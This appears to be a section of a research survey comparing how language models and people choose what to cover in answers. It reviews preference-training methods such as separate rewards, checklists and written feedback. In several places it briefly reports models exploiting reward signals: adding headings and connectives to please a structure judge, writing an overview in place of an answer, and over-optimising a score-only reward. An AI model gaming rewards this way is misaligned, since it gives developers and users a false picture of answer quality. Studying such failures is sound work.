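The researchers checked each step of this measurement. Outside annotators judged 76% of a sample of the listed readings reasonable. Quiz players wrote their own readings for 30 questions, and the models' lists contained 78% of those readings. Of 100 sampled matches between answers and readings, 87 were valid. The lists may favour models somewhat, because they leave out some readings that only people thought of. But GPT-4o, which helped write the lists, scored only two points above the average model when it answered the questions.

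A bigger problem is that people and models answered under different conditions. The models received only the question, while people on Reddit could also read any text the asker had posted below it. People could also see earlier comments, which they had little reason to repeat. The researchers also didn't match the answers for length, so a one-line comment counted as much as a five-sentence reply. These differences would make human answers narrower even if people and models had the same judgement about what to cover.

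Questions whose meaning people mostly agree on provide better evidence of a difference in judgement. On these questions, models tended either to settle on a different interpretation or to give answers spread across several. For example, people usually took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about how the person was drinking, while models discussed the legal drinking age or medicines that interact with alcohol.

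However, the method exaggerates how much people agree. It weights each human answer by its upvotes, then turns the totals into shares with softmax, which raises e to the power of each total. If one reading leads another by four upvotes, it gets 98% of their combined share. The models' answers have no upvotes, so one reading can lead another by at most twelve. People would therefore often look more decisive than models even if both were equally divided.

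Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau found in *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style* that models' answers were closer in meaning to the question than people's answers were. This may seem to be the opposite result, but an answer can stay close to the question by covering everything the question might mean. Someone who guesses an unstated purpose and responds to that may move further from the question's wording and still give a more useful answer.

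### Uniform answers

Models also use a narrower range of tactics than people do when they write to someone in distress, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), which compared model and human replies to Reddit posts. The tactics models used most were also the ones people used most, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models were told to stay within 150 words, while the human writers had no limit and averaged about 234, which may have given people more room for unusual tactics.

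The study's comparison between models and people also depends heavily on which people researchers choose. The study included a second set of human replies, the top-rated Reddit responses of at least 100 words. The correlation between the two human groups' use of tactics was only 0.37, so a model can resemble one group of good human writers and differ widely from another.

*I understand your perspective* (2026) examined counter-arguments that three older models wrote for a Reddit debate forum, and found something like breadth in them. Most human comments relied on a single kind of social appeal, while the models combined several in one message. Nearly every model message used trust-building language, often opening with the phrase in the paper's title.

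A model that always answers in the same way may still be able to answer in other ways. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with requests such as a short story about a well-known chemist. Ten attempts at a request produced an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. When the researchers explicitly sought diversity, every model produced more names in the same number of responses. In a similar test with mathematical proofs, the models' usual answers left out several known strategies.

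That makes the failure of community guidelines in *DiscoTrace* harder to interpret. A guideline describes what a community wants, but it may leave out much of what members do without thinking. The models may have lacked the right information about the community, or had it and kept to their usual strategy.

### What models favour when they write and when they judge

If models can recognise a good strategy that they don't use, their answers are a poor guide to what they have learned. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, looked for such a gap with a method called PROFILE. It gives each factor, such as length or relevance, the score

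(C − D) / (C + D + T).

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer has more of the factor, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. If the preferred answer is longer in 70 pairs, shorter in 20 and equally long in 10, length scores 0.5.

The researchers took people's preferences from existing datasets. To find what a model favours when writing, they asked it to write answers that would earn each score from 1 to 5, and treated the answer with the higher target score as the one the model preferred. They also had each model judge pairs that people had already judged. They ranked the factors for people and for models and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

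The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. The last two columns cover choices between whole summaries. One shows how often people preferred the model's summary with the higher target score, and the other shows how often the model's judgement of an existing pair of summaries matched people's.

| Model | τ when writing | τ when judging | People preferred the higher target | Model's judgement matched people's |
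|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.156 | 0.822 | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.289 | 0.778 | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.111 | 0.733 | 75.6% | 70.5% |
| Tülu 2.5, 70B reward model | 0.111 | 0.644 | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| Mixtral | 0.200 | 0.244 | 67.8% | 52.6% |

Ten factors form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.822 means that GPT-4o put 41 pairs in the same order as people did when it was judging. When it was writing, its order matched theirs on 26 pairs, and chance would give 22 or 23.

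As in *DecipherPref*, people cared most about whether a summary served the post's purpose. Length came fifth for them, but GPT-4o and Gemini put it first when writing. In one example, GPT-4o's best summary of a post about an unpaid gas bill mentioned that the poster was new to Reddit, but people preferred a shorter version that left this out.

Oh and colleagues conclude that models follow human priorities when they judge but not when they write. If that is right, it counts against the strong conclusion, since the models would already have learned something about good coverage and would only be failing to apply it.

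The gap looks much smaller in the last two columns. People agreed with GPT-4o about which of its own summaries was better almost as often as GPT-4o agreed with people about existing pairs. For Llama and Mixtral, agreement was higher when they wrote than when they judged. The low values of τ for writing may be partly due to the choice of pairs. When judging, the models saw the same pairs as people, but the summaries they wrote for different target scores varied widely in length. Length could therefore rank first even if people liked the longer summaries for their content.

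A model can also have a high τ and still often disagree with people's choices. The Tülu model ranked the factors much as people did when judging, but matched their choices only 52% of the time, close to chance. GPT-4o's better judgement could come from its original training text, so it doesn't show that preference pairs taught it what to cover.

To improve the models' writing, the researchers first fine-tuned the Tülu model on 4,000 summaries that it had ranked itself. This raised its τ from 0.111 to 0.156, which means that one more of the 45 pairs of factors was in the same order as in people's ranking. Fine-tuning on summaries that people preferred lowered τ to −0.111. The τ between two unrelated rankings of ten factors often differs from zero by 0.25, so neither change means much.

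Written feedback seemed to help more. When GPT-4o revised its summaries using an evaluator's reasons for preferring one draft, the changes correlated with human preferences (τ = 0.45). Without feedback, the correlation was negative. The test used only 100 samples, but it suggests that a model can act on stated reasons for a choice.

### Forum votes and choices between two answers

Forum votes are another standard for judging answers, and voters seem to reward different qualities. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, divided them into four levels, and asked models to write answers that would reach each level.

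DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers on three dimensions:

- Logic covers explicit claims and the support for them.
- Affect covers appeals to emotions and values.
- Expression covers how striking and memorable the answer is.

As the target level rose, the models added more evidence, causal explanation and step-by-step justification. In the real answers, explicit logic had a weak negative association with votes, while affect and expression had stronger positive ones. Zhang and colleagues call the models' tendency "logic overbinding". Logic here overlaps with structure because it includes the links between a claim and its reasons.

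The researchers also trained a simple predictor to rank answers from these scores. When trained on real answers, it ranked the models' answers with a correlation of 0.759 with their target levels, but when trained on the models' answers, it ranked real answers with a correlation of −0.073 with their votes. Models asked for a better answer evidently added the qualities that go with votes, but they also added explicit logic. The predictor trained on their answers relied more on logic, which was useless for ranking real answers. This resembles the argument's third premise, although the training labels here were target levels, not human choices.

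Four AI judges also did worse than chance at picking the most popular of four real answers, succeeding 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Oh and colleagues' results for GPT-4o therefore don't extend to every kind of human preference.

In 134 side-by-side comparisons, 100 annotators preferred answers written directly by models to human-written ones 60.4% of the time, though they found the model's answer more human in only 6.7%. With over-explained passages removed, the model answers won 67.4% of the time, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

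If those annotators had been producing training data, their choices would have favoured the models' existing approach over the human forum writers' approach. A gap between models and popular human answers therefore doesn't show that preference pairs failed to convey what people wanted. People may want different things when comparing two answers than when scrolling through a forum. Votes can also be distorted even when answers are ranked within each question, since an answer posted early has more time to collect them.

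Examples may convey a strategy better than instructions do. When the researchers gave a model a real answer from the target level, the measured distance between its answers and real ones fell by 27% to 49%, depending on the model. They did not test community guidelines, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of *DiscoTrace*.

### Base models and chat models

Comparing people with finished chat models can't show where a difference began. Base models give researchers a point of comparison from before any fine-tuning.

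Reinhart and colleagues used base models in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025). According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), each model received 500 words written by a person and wrote the next 500. The researchers measured 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. A classifier using these features chose a text's correct source from seven options (six models and people) 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

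Chat models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. An example is "keeping the butter safe" in "Salt slows bacteria, keeping the butter safe". The clause attaches a result to a claim without a word such as "so", so using it is a small choice about structure as well as style. The base versions of Llama came closer to human text than the chat versions did.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), by Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, reached a similar result. A base version of Llama 3.1 matched human texts best overall, and the old base model davinci-002 also did well. On some texts, a chat version of GPT-3.5 failed completely, producing continuations that all had nearly the same stylistic measurements. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), the same researchers add that models' departures from human style vary with genre and that there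 is no single "AI language".

These results suggest that something after the original training was responsible, but they don't isolate the effect of preference training. Milička and colleagues give several possible reasons for davinci-002's success, any of which could have preserved its variety. The model had no instruction fine-tuning or RLHF, and it predated the use of text from earlier language models as training data.

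Other comparisons leave the cause just as uncertain. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer chat models, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from other changes between model generations. *How Do LLMs Ask Questions* found that the effect of alignment tuning on models' questions depended heavily on the model.

Slocum and colleagues' observation about repetitive structure is still the clearest evidence against preference training, but it does not establish that such training makes models address more interpretations of a question.

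### Possible causes of breadth and uniformity

Srikanth and colleagues (2025) suggest that breadth may result from training models to satisfy people. Their experiment can't test this, because all twelve models had already been instruction-tuned. Oh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also compare people with finished models, and *DiscoTrace* compares people with models rather than comparing stages of training.

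Preference labels could well encourage breadth, either through guidelines such as HelpSteer3-Preference's rule on ambiguity or by rewarding length. But raters don't always favour breadth. In Movva and colleagues' study, Reddit users preferred definitive answers.

The breadth of models' answers can't by itself show that preference labels leave coverage unguided. If the labels cause that breadth, they are guiding coverage. If they don't, the breadth is weak evidence about what preference training does.

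Preference training can also produce uniformity after learning people's preferences correctly. The usual RLHF objective, which balances reward against distance from the starting model, has a known solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the verdict on butter or the survey, and 62% of raters prefer the verdict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the verdict scores 0.5 points higher than the survey. With β = 1, the trained model writes the verdict 62% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. Collecting better labels would not stop training from exaggerating the majority this way, because the reward model has already learned exactly how divided the raters are.

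A model's answers could also become uniform before preference training begins, if developers fine-tune it on example answers from a model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. *SCAR* (2024) observed that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers often followed a consistent structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while answers by many different people varied more. The model's answers were also more predictable in content. When asked about sorting algorithms, it kept to standard ones such as merge sort, while people sometimes chose unusual ones such as Stoogesort.

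The way researchers sample answers also affects the results. Srikanth and colleagues had each of the twelve models always choose the most probable next word, which removes random variation. Differences between models would remain, but any one model would look less varied than it does in normal use. Milička and colleagues found that one model matched human style very well with ordinary random sampling and very badly without it.

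System prompts, the standing instructions that developers add to a chat product, could also encourage thorough or cautious answers. They are less likely to explain the 77% figure, because the researchers supplied their own short prompt and ran models from several developers. System prompts could still affect the answers that users of a particular product see.

### When breadth is a fault

A model with no information about the asker has good reason to cover more than a person who knows something about them. Suppose the butter question is about safety with probability 0.80, flavour with probability 0.15 and baking with probability 0.05. Answering the asker's real question adds 1 to the answer's value, and each extra sentence subtracts 0.1 because it takes up every reader's time and attention. A sentence on flavour is worth adding because its expected benefit of 0.15 is more than 0.1, but a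 sentence on baking is not. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a good answer would cover all three.

How broad an answer should be depends on what the answerer knows and how much readers mind extra text. Someone who has read the rest of a Reddit post may be right to give a narrower answer than a model that has seen only the title. Someone asking on Reddit can also get answers from several people, while someone using a chat model usually gets one answer.

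Srikanth and colleagues' data include cases in which a narrow human answer failed. One person asked why the TI-84 calculator was still so "huge" after 20 years. The answerer took "huge" to mean popular and explained why schools use the calculator, but the asker wanted to know why it was so bulky. An answer covering both readings would have helped. Such cases are common in the data because the researchers drew 400 of their 500 exchanges from those in which the asker seemed dissatisfied, so breadth is probably more useful on these questions than on ordinary ones.

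Askers' replies also suggest that breadth helps most when a question is unclear. When people interpreted a question in many ways, askers were more likely to say an answer had met their need, and the successful answers tended to contain more information or something the asker had not considered. For instance, someone who asked about the resting position of the tongue learned that it can depend on a person's native language. But askers replied to only about 7% of comments, and most of their replies did not make clear whether the answer had met their need.

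A broad answer is harder to justify when the likely meaning is clear or a wrong guess is easy to correct. A chat user can explain what they meant within seconds, so a model could often answer the most likely reading and offer to address another. People on Reddit often narrow a question down through such exchanges. Preference data may discourage models from asking clarifying questions, since raters in HH-RLHF tended to favour direct advice over them.

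To find out whether models' answers are too broad, researchers would need to ask the people who posed the questions whether those answers met their needs and whether the extra readings got in the way. Srikanth and colleagues had such feedback only for human answers.

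## Training trials that separate the factors

If models fail to learn coverage and structure because the training signal mixes them with other features, a signal that separates them should improve both. Researchers have tried rating features separately, building pairs of answers around one criterion, rewarding structure directly and grading answers against checklists. A fair test would compare each method with an ordinary training signal, using the same prompts, amount of data and grader. Few trials keep all three the same, and in most recent trials a language model grades the answers.

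### Separate rewards for relevance, accuracy and completeness

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran an early test with human raters. They trained a small model to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Raters marked three kinds of fault in its answers:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases
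- false or unverifiable sentences
- missing information, which they judged for the answer as a whole

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the three kinds of fault, then trained the answering model on a weighted sum of the three rewards. For comparison, the same group of raters gave the usual preference judgments between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a single reward model on those judgments. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, and both training runs began with the same model.

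On 200 test questions, raters found answers from the model trained with separate rewards more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters judged the model's answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Separating the rewards therefore seems to have improved coverage, but it's unclear whether it made the answers better as a whole.

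Ordinary preference training also made relevance worse. By the relevance model's count, the share of phrases free of the first kind of fault fell from 51.3% to 48.2% after preference training, but was unchanged at 51.3% after training with separate rewards. Human raters found the same decline after preference training.

Wu and colleagues trained the completeness reward model on pairs of answers, using the raters' marks to determine which answer left out less, and fitted it with the Bradley–Terry formula. It predicted the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary preference model predicted raters' overall choices 57.2% of the time. A model can evidently learn something about coverage from a single label per pair when that label refers only to coverage.

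When the researchers removed the relevance reward but kept the one for completeness, the model copied large parts of the passages, and its answers became about three-quarters longer. When they removed the completeness reward instead, answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information. The model is still trained on a single number, as in ordinary RLHF, but here that number is a weighted sum of rewards, and developers know the weights and can change them. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer by about a third.

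Knowing the weights doesn't determine which points are relevant to a question. The researchers examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them concerned background information that could reasonably be judged relevant or irrelevant. The same problem arises in the survey of readings about butter. A separate label for relevance helps only if raters can resolve this problem.

The test also favours separate rewards somewhat, because the raters judged the final answers by the same kinds of fault that those rewards targeted. The separate rewards for relevance and accuracy came after each phrase or sentence, while the ordinary reward came only at the end, so some of the benefit may come from showing the model where a fault was. The trial provides little evidence about structure, because it grouped incoherence with irrelevance and repetition.

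### Asking raters about single features

Raters can also answer questions about individual features after making an ordinary choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combine both kinds of answer in one training objective:

loss = (1 − β) · loss on overall choices + β · loss on feature choices.

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature questions count. In another version, the rater describes which features mattered, and the method treats the rest as irrelevant. It then creates new pairs by swapping the irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the original label. For example, someone who prefers one mushroom to another for its colour and shape should still prefer it after the two mushrooms' weights are swapped.

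In tasks involving mushrooms and airline flights, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from overall choices alone. A user study found that the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort. Neither task involved judging writing.

In the earlier worked example, each extra point came with 100 more words, and the fuller answer won 77% of the time. Suppose raters say that only coverage mattered. Swapping the lengths then creates pairs in which the answer with one more point is 100 words shorter but still wins 77% of the time. A reward model fitted to both sets gives coverage a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of zero. The true weights were 1.0 and 0.2, so this is much better than attributing the preference entirely to length, but it misses the raters' unreported preference for longer answers. Such errors are likely because raters seldom mention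 influences such as a confident tone.

Swapping features is also harder in prose. A researcher can swap two numbers in a description of mushrooms, but swapping the lengths of two answers means rewriting both. If the answers contain different points, it isn't clear what swapping their structures would mean. Peng and colleagues assume that a person's overall preference is a weighted sum of preferences about features, but acknowledge that some preferences don't divide up this way. The value of putting a reason before a verdict, for example, may depend on the reason.

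### Pairs built to follow a rule

Instead of asking raters for their reasons, developers can decide the reason for a preference before they make the pair. Rosset and colleagues began with pairs of Stack Exchange answers, in which the answer with more upvotes counted as better, and added pairs built according to five rules. Three of the rules concern evidence and truth. The other two concern coverage:

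- Relevance: an answer to the question beats a popular answer to a related question.
- Thoroughness: a language model's combination of the two most upvoted answers beats any answer with fewer upvotes.

The relevance rule isolates relevance fairly well. For the butter question, the rejected answer might be a well-liked explanation of how to store milk. People on the same site wrote both answers, so length and style are weak clues to which one is preferred, and a reward model has to compare the content with the question. The thoroughness rule isolates thoroughness less well, because a model wrote the preferred answer and a person wrote the rejected one. The preferred answer is probably also longer, since it combines others. A reward model could therefore satisfy this rule by preferring long or machine-written text.

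The researchers trained the same small model on different combinations of pairs for the same number of steps. The table gives two of their tests. In the first, the model ranks answers to a Stack Exchange question among answers to related questions. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. In the second, the model predicts people's choices between two WebGPT answers.

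| Training pairs | Ranking score | WebGPT choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 31.2 | 51.1% |
| Upvotes and relevance | 64.3 | 55.7% |
| All rules except thoroughness | 65.8 | 58.6% |
| All rules | 64.6 | 58.1% |
| No model: longer answer always wins | 15.0 | 56.7% |

The relevance pairs more than doubled the ranking score, but the ranking test contains the same kind of distractor as those pairs. The result shows that a reward model can learn from pairs whether an answer is relevant to the question. Choosing between two relevant answers is harder. On the WebGPT choices, adding the thoroughness rule didn't help, and the best of these small models beat the length rule by only about two percentage points. The researchers did not train a chat model with any of these reward models.

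### Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis

In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) begin with the same complaint as the argument under test. Their method, CAPS, starts from a written criterion and looks for pairs that demonstrate it:

1. A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, and models of several sizes answer each prompt.
2. An AI judge scores from 1 to 10 how well each answer meets the criterion. In a separate request, the same judge scores the answer's overall quality without seeing the criterion.
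3. The method drops a prompt unless answers that meet the criterion also have moderately higher overall scores.
4. It pairs answers that meet the criterion with answers that don't, and ranks the pairs.

The ranking uses an attribution ratio. If Δ_A is the gap between two answers on the criterion and Δ_B is the gap in overall quality, then

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B).

One published example is a request for several ways to say "thank you for your help". The criterion is whether the alternatives are varied and accurate. The chosen answer scored 9 on the criterion and 10 overall, and the rejected answer scored 5 and 9. The gaps are 4 on the criterion and 1 overall, and the ratio is 4 / 4 = 1, the highest possible value. CAPS keeps pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6.

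The ratio reaches 1 whenever the criterion gap is at least as large as the overall gap, so two answers with a ratio of 1 can still differ in other ways. The rejected answer lists five near-identical phrases and the chosen one lists about twice as many phrases, so the two differ in number of items and length as well as variety.

CAPS ranks pairs by the ratio multiplied by the overall gap. This product equals the smaller of Δ_A and Δ_B, so pairs with large gaps on both scores rank highest. This makes it more likely that the criterion contributed to the preference. However, CAPS has no separate check on length or tone, so the pairs it selects are not strictly matched.

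Wang and colleagues tested the selection method by drawing different training pairs from the same pool of answers, so their comparison is better controlled than most. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter model on a test of precise instructions and a test of legal practice.

| How the researchers selected pairs | Instructions (IFBench) | Legal practice (PLawBench) |
|---|---|---|
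| No preference training | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| At random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| By overall score only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| By criterion score only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| By both scores, with all the CAPS filters | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Selecting on both scores did best in each case, but the results come from single training runs. The instruction scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test prompts, so the 3.3-point lead over selection by overall score would be ten prompts. Neither test measures whether a model picks the right points to cover when the user asks an open question without spelling out its requirements.

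A creative-writing test comes closer to that. The model scored 59.0 both before training and after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, but 74.5 after training on 20,000 CAPS pairs. The separation of criteria may explain only part of this large difference, because the two datasets also have different prompts, answers and labellers. When the researchers limited CAPS to 5,000 criteria from HelpSteer3, training on 6,500 of its pairs gave an IFBench score of 32.3, compared with 31.3 for 10,000 of the human-labelled pairs, a gain in efficiency they call moderate.

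The origin of the general criteria complicates the strong conclusion. Software extracted them from the HelpSteer3 preference pairs, so ordinary human choices may have supplied the knowledge of what matters. The extraction tool may also have added reasons the raters never had in mind. In the last step, the chat model learned by direct preference optimisation from ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without the criteria, so if CAPS did teach strategy, such pairs were enough to convey it.

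### Opposite preferences for the same two answers

A pair of answers can separate general quality from suitability if two readers disagree about which is better. Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Same Verdict, Different Readers* to train a model that rewrites fact-checking explanations for particular readers. For each claim, a language model wrote four explanations with the same verdict. One gave the verdict first with minimal support, one followed the evidence, one followed the reasoning and one used plain language. Another model checked that the evidence supported each explanation.

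A language model simulated the readers. For each one, it received a profile that included age, education, news habits and a tendency towards deliberation or intuition, and then chose the explanation that person would prefer. The researchers looked for what they call reciprocal pairs, in which one reader preferred explanation A to B and another preferred B to A.

If A is better written, that counts in its favour for both readers, so it can't explain why they disagree. The same is true of length, tone and accuracy if both readers value them equally. A model that ignored the profiles would have to score A and B equally, because each wins once. To fit both choices, the model has to learn how the preferred explanation changes with the reader.

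The table shows how often a rewrite both stayed faithful to the evidence and beat the original explanation. A rewrite beat the original only if the simulated reader preferred it whichever of the two came first.

| Training | Faithful and preferred |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred explanations | 77.3% |
| The same, then pairs of preferred and original explanations | 74.5% |
| The same fine-tuning, then reciprocal pairs | 78.9% |
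| Reciprocal pairs, then comparisons of the model's own rewrites | 83.8% |

The graders and the base model were the same throughout. Ordinary pairs made the results slightly worse, and reciprocal pairs made them slightly better. The two kinds of pair also contain different rejected answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the signals.

A second test gives better evidence that the model learned to adapt to the reader. Wen and colleagues compared explanations written for the right reader with explanations written for another, randomly chosen reader of the same claim. Averaged over three AI judges, the right reader's version won about 75% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Two of those judges were not used to form the training preferences. A model that had only learned to write better explanations for everyone would not produce this result.

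Pairwise choices can therefore teach a model to vary its strategy, at least when the choices come from simulated readers and the model is given a profile of the reader, which it would lack in an ordinary chat. It is less clear which part of the strategy the model learned, because length, coverage and structure varied together, although the researchers held the verdict and faithfulness to the evidence constant. In the published examples, intuitive readers get an explanation of a sentence or two, while deliberate readers get several paragraphs. The four original explanations could also draw on different evidence.

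### Rewards for structure

Kim and colleagues rewarded structure directly, without using preferences, in two ways. The first reward was the average of three scores from 0 to 5, which a language model with 72 billion parameters gave each essay for logical flow, organisation from general to specific, and balance between points.

The second reward uses rhetorical structure theory. A parser turns the essay into a tree of related units, and software counts recurring patterns in the tree, such as a contrast inside an elaboration. A classifier uses these counts and the text to estimate the probability that a person wrote the essay, and the reward rises with that probability. Each pattern more typical of human writing also adds a bonus of half a point, divided equally among the words or word pieces it covers.

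The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each reward on about 26,000 essay prompts. They compared these models with the starting model and with a version trained by RLHF using an existing OpenAssistant reward model. GPT-4o judged essays written for 1,000 test prompts and generally preferred those from the structurally trained models, and the second reward produced the largest gains.

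The models also summarised long US government reports, a task outside their essay training. The scores below measure how much the models' summaries overlap with experts' summaries in single words and in two-word sequences.

| Model | Single words | Two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.2 | 20.1 |
| RLHF with the OpenAssistant reward model | 53.3 | 20.3 |
| Reward for flow, organisation and balance | 55.5 | 21.4 |
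| Reward for human-like discourse patterns | 55.9 | 21.7 |

Ordinary RLHF hardly changed the summaries, while either structural reward raised single-word overlap by more than two points. Matching more of an expert's words suggests better coverage but is little evidence of better order. Some of the gain could also come from longer summaries, since training penalised essays shorter than a target length.

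The share of patterns typical of human writing rose and then levelled off during training with the second reward, but slowly fell under ordinary RLHF. This is some of the most direct evidence that a standard preference reward can fail to guide structure usefully, or even push it away from human practice. However, it comes from one reward model, trained on preferences between answers to questions, not essays. A model trained on essay preferences might have done better. The prior data and the graders also differ, as well as the target, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of separating structure from other features.

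Models can also exploit a reward for structure. The first reward led models to use more connectives such as "therefore" and more headings such as "Claim 1" and "Conclusion". These can help a reader, but they are also signs of organisation that a judge can easily notice. The classifier behind the second reward takes the text as input as well as the patterns, so human-sounding words might raise the score without any change in structure. Scores on the two rewards had little or no correlation, which suggests that good structure involves more than one quality and that a single reward cannot capture it all.

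An essay can be well structured and still get its facts wrong. One of the published sample essays is organised around a claim, an objection and examples, but it wrongly introduces John Stuart Mill as a leading moral relativist.

### Checklists for each prompt

A checklist can change with the prompt, unlike fixed criteria such as flow or completeness. This matters for coverage because the points an answer should include also depend on the prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a large language model to write checklists for 130,000 real user prompts. For each prompt, the model listed the ways an answer could fail, based on answers of varying quality, and turned them into yes-or-no requirements, each with a weight of up to 100.

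The same model then scored pairs of answers from a smaller model on every requirement, with help from short programs for requirements that code can check. The answer with the higher weighted average counted as better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on at least one requirement and used them for direct preference optimisation.

For a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the command of fire crews, the checklist had these requirements:

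| Requirement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains how dyspraxia affects incident command | 100 |
| Has a logical flow of information | 90 |
| Covers several ways in which it does so | 80 |
| Contains no irrelevant information | 75 |
| Is concise | 75 |

This separates coverage from structure more clearly than any ordinary preference label does. But the scores are still combined into one number, so a model can trade one requirement against another. Suppose an extra paragraph raises the score for covering several effects by 20 points and lowers the score for concision by 20. The total rises by (80 × 20 − 75 × 20) / 420, or about 0.2 points, so training would slightly favour the longer answer.

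In early experiments, models sometimes took a worse shortcut by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, with a weight of 100, that the response be direct, suitable in tone, and free of excessive or off-topic material. If the extra paragraph about dyspraxia also lowers the score on this requirement by 20 points, the gain of 0.2 becomes a loss of about 3.7. Developers can see and correct such a trade-off in a checklist, while an ordinary reward model hides it, but the checklist's weights are still a language model's guesses about what matters.

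The table compares six versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model. The same large model served as the judge for rows two to four. InFoBench and IFEval test whether answers meet explicit requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general prompts. Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for style and AlpacaEval scores for length.

| Source of the preference labels | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
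|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 77.3 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge giving one overall score | 76.1 | 75.2 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge scoring four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 74.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge using a checklist for each prompt | 84.1 | 78.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several rewards | 83.5 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork, a reward model with a single score | 82.0 | 76.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

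The comparison between a checklist and one overall score comes closest to a controlled test that separates the factors. Both versions used the same prompts, judge model and training method, and the checklist did better on all four benchmarks. A more capable judge therefore can't explain the difference, but each version chose its own 40% of pairs, and only the checklist had help from programs. The checklist made the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. Without one, the judge gave full marks to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of nonsense in several languages.

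The last row is evidence against the claim in the paper's title. A reward model with a single score beat the checklists on both general benchmarks, even after adjustments for style or length. ArmoRM beat Skywork on only one of the four tests and tied on another, but the two also differ in size and training, so we can learn little from this about the value of combining several rewards. Checklists seem most useful when a prompt states many requirements. They may add less when the user lets the model choose which points to make, which is where rhetorical strategy matters most.

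The researchers also report a gain on content requirements, such as an instruction to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The model met 60.0% of these requirements before training and 66.4% after training with both the judge's scores and the programs. Training with only the judge's scores gave 55.2%, with only the programs 59.2%, and with Skywork 52.8%. The scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests about 125 test items and a gain of eight. It would be odd for two signals that each made coverage slightly worse to improve it together, so chance may have played a large part.

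How the large model wrote the checklists also mattered. When it used only the prompts, without flawed answers, the IFEval score was 76.9, slightly below the starting model's, although the InFoBench score was just as high. Listing criteria separately is not enough if the list mostly repeats the prompt.

### Scores and written comments

Written feedback gives reasons without requiring a list. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared it with scores alone in a trial on 1,000-word short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing a detailed assessment of each story and then scoring it out of 100. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the stories, and another copy of it served as the reward model.

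One reward model learned to reproduce the expert's whole written assessment, including the score. Another was trained on the same number of stories but learned to predict only the score. The researchers repeatedly updated both with new feedback during training. With the score-only model, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps of every update. The model trained on written assessments was much more robust. It eventually produced the same improvement as training on the expert's own scores, with about a third as many assessments.

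When the expert scored every story directly, training on its single number raised the average score by 39 points. A number that combines plot, language, structure and everything else can evidently guide a model well if a capable judge scores each new story. The difficulty came when a weaker model had to infer from past scores what the expert would think of new stories, and reasons helped with that step.

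The scores may not have been necessary. With less data, reward models trained with the expert's comments alone did as well as those that also had its scores. Both recovered about 80% of the possible improvement.

The trial holds the expert, the starting model and the amount of data constant, so it compares reward models more fairly than *Beyond Correctness* does. But only the reward model trained on assessments reasons before it scores. Researchers would also need to train a reasoning model on scores alone to find out whether the expert's reasons made the difference. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The expert that supplied the feedback also judged the final stories, and its approval might not match that of human readers.

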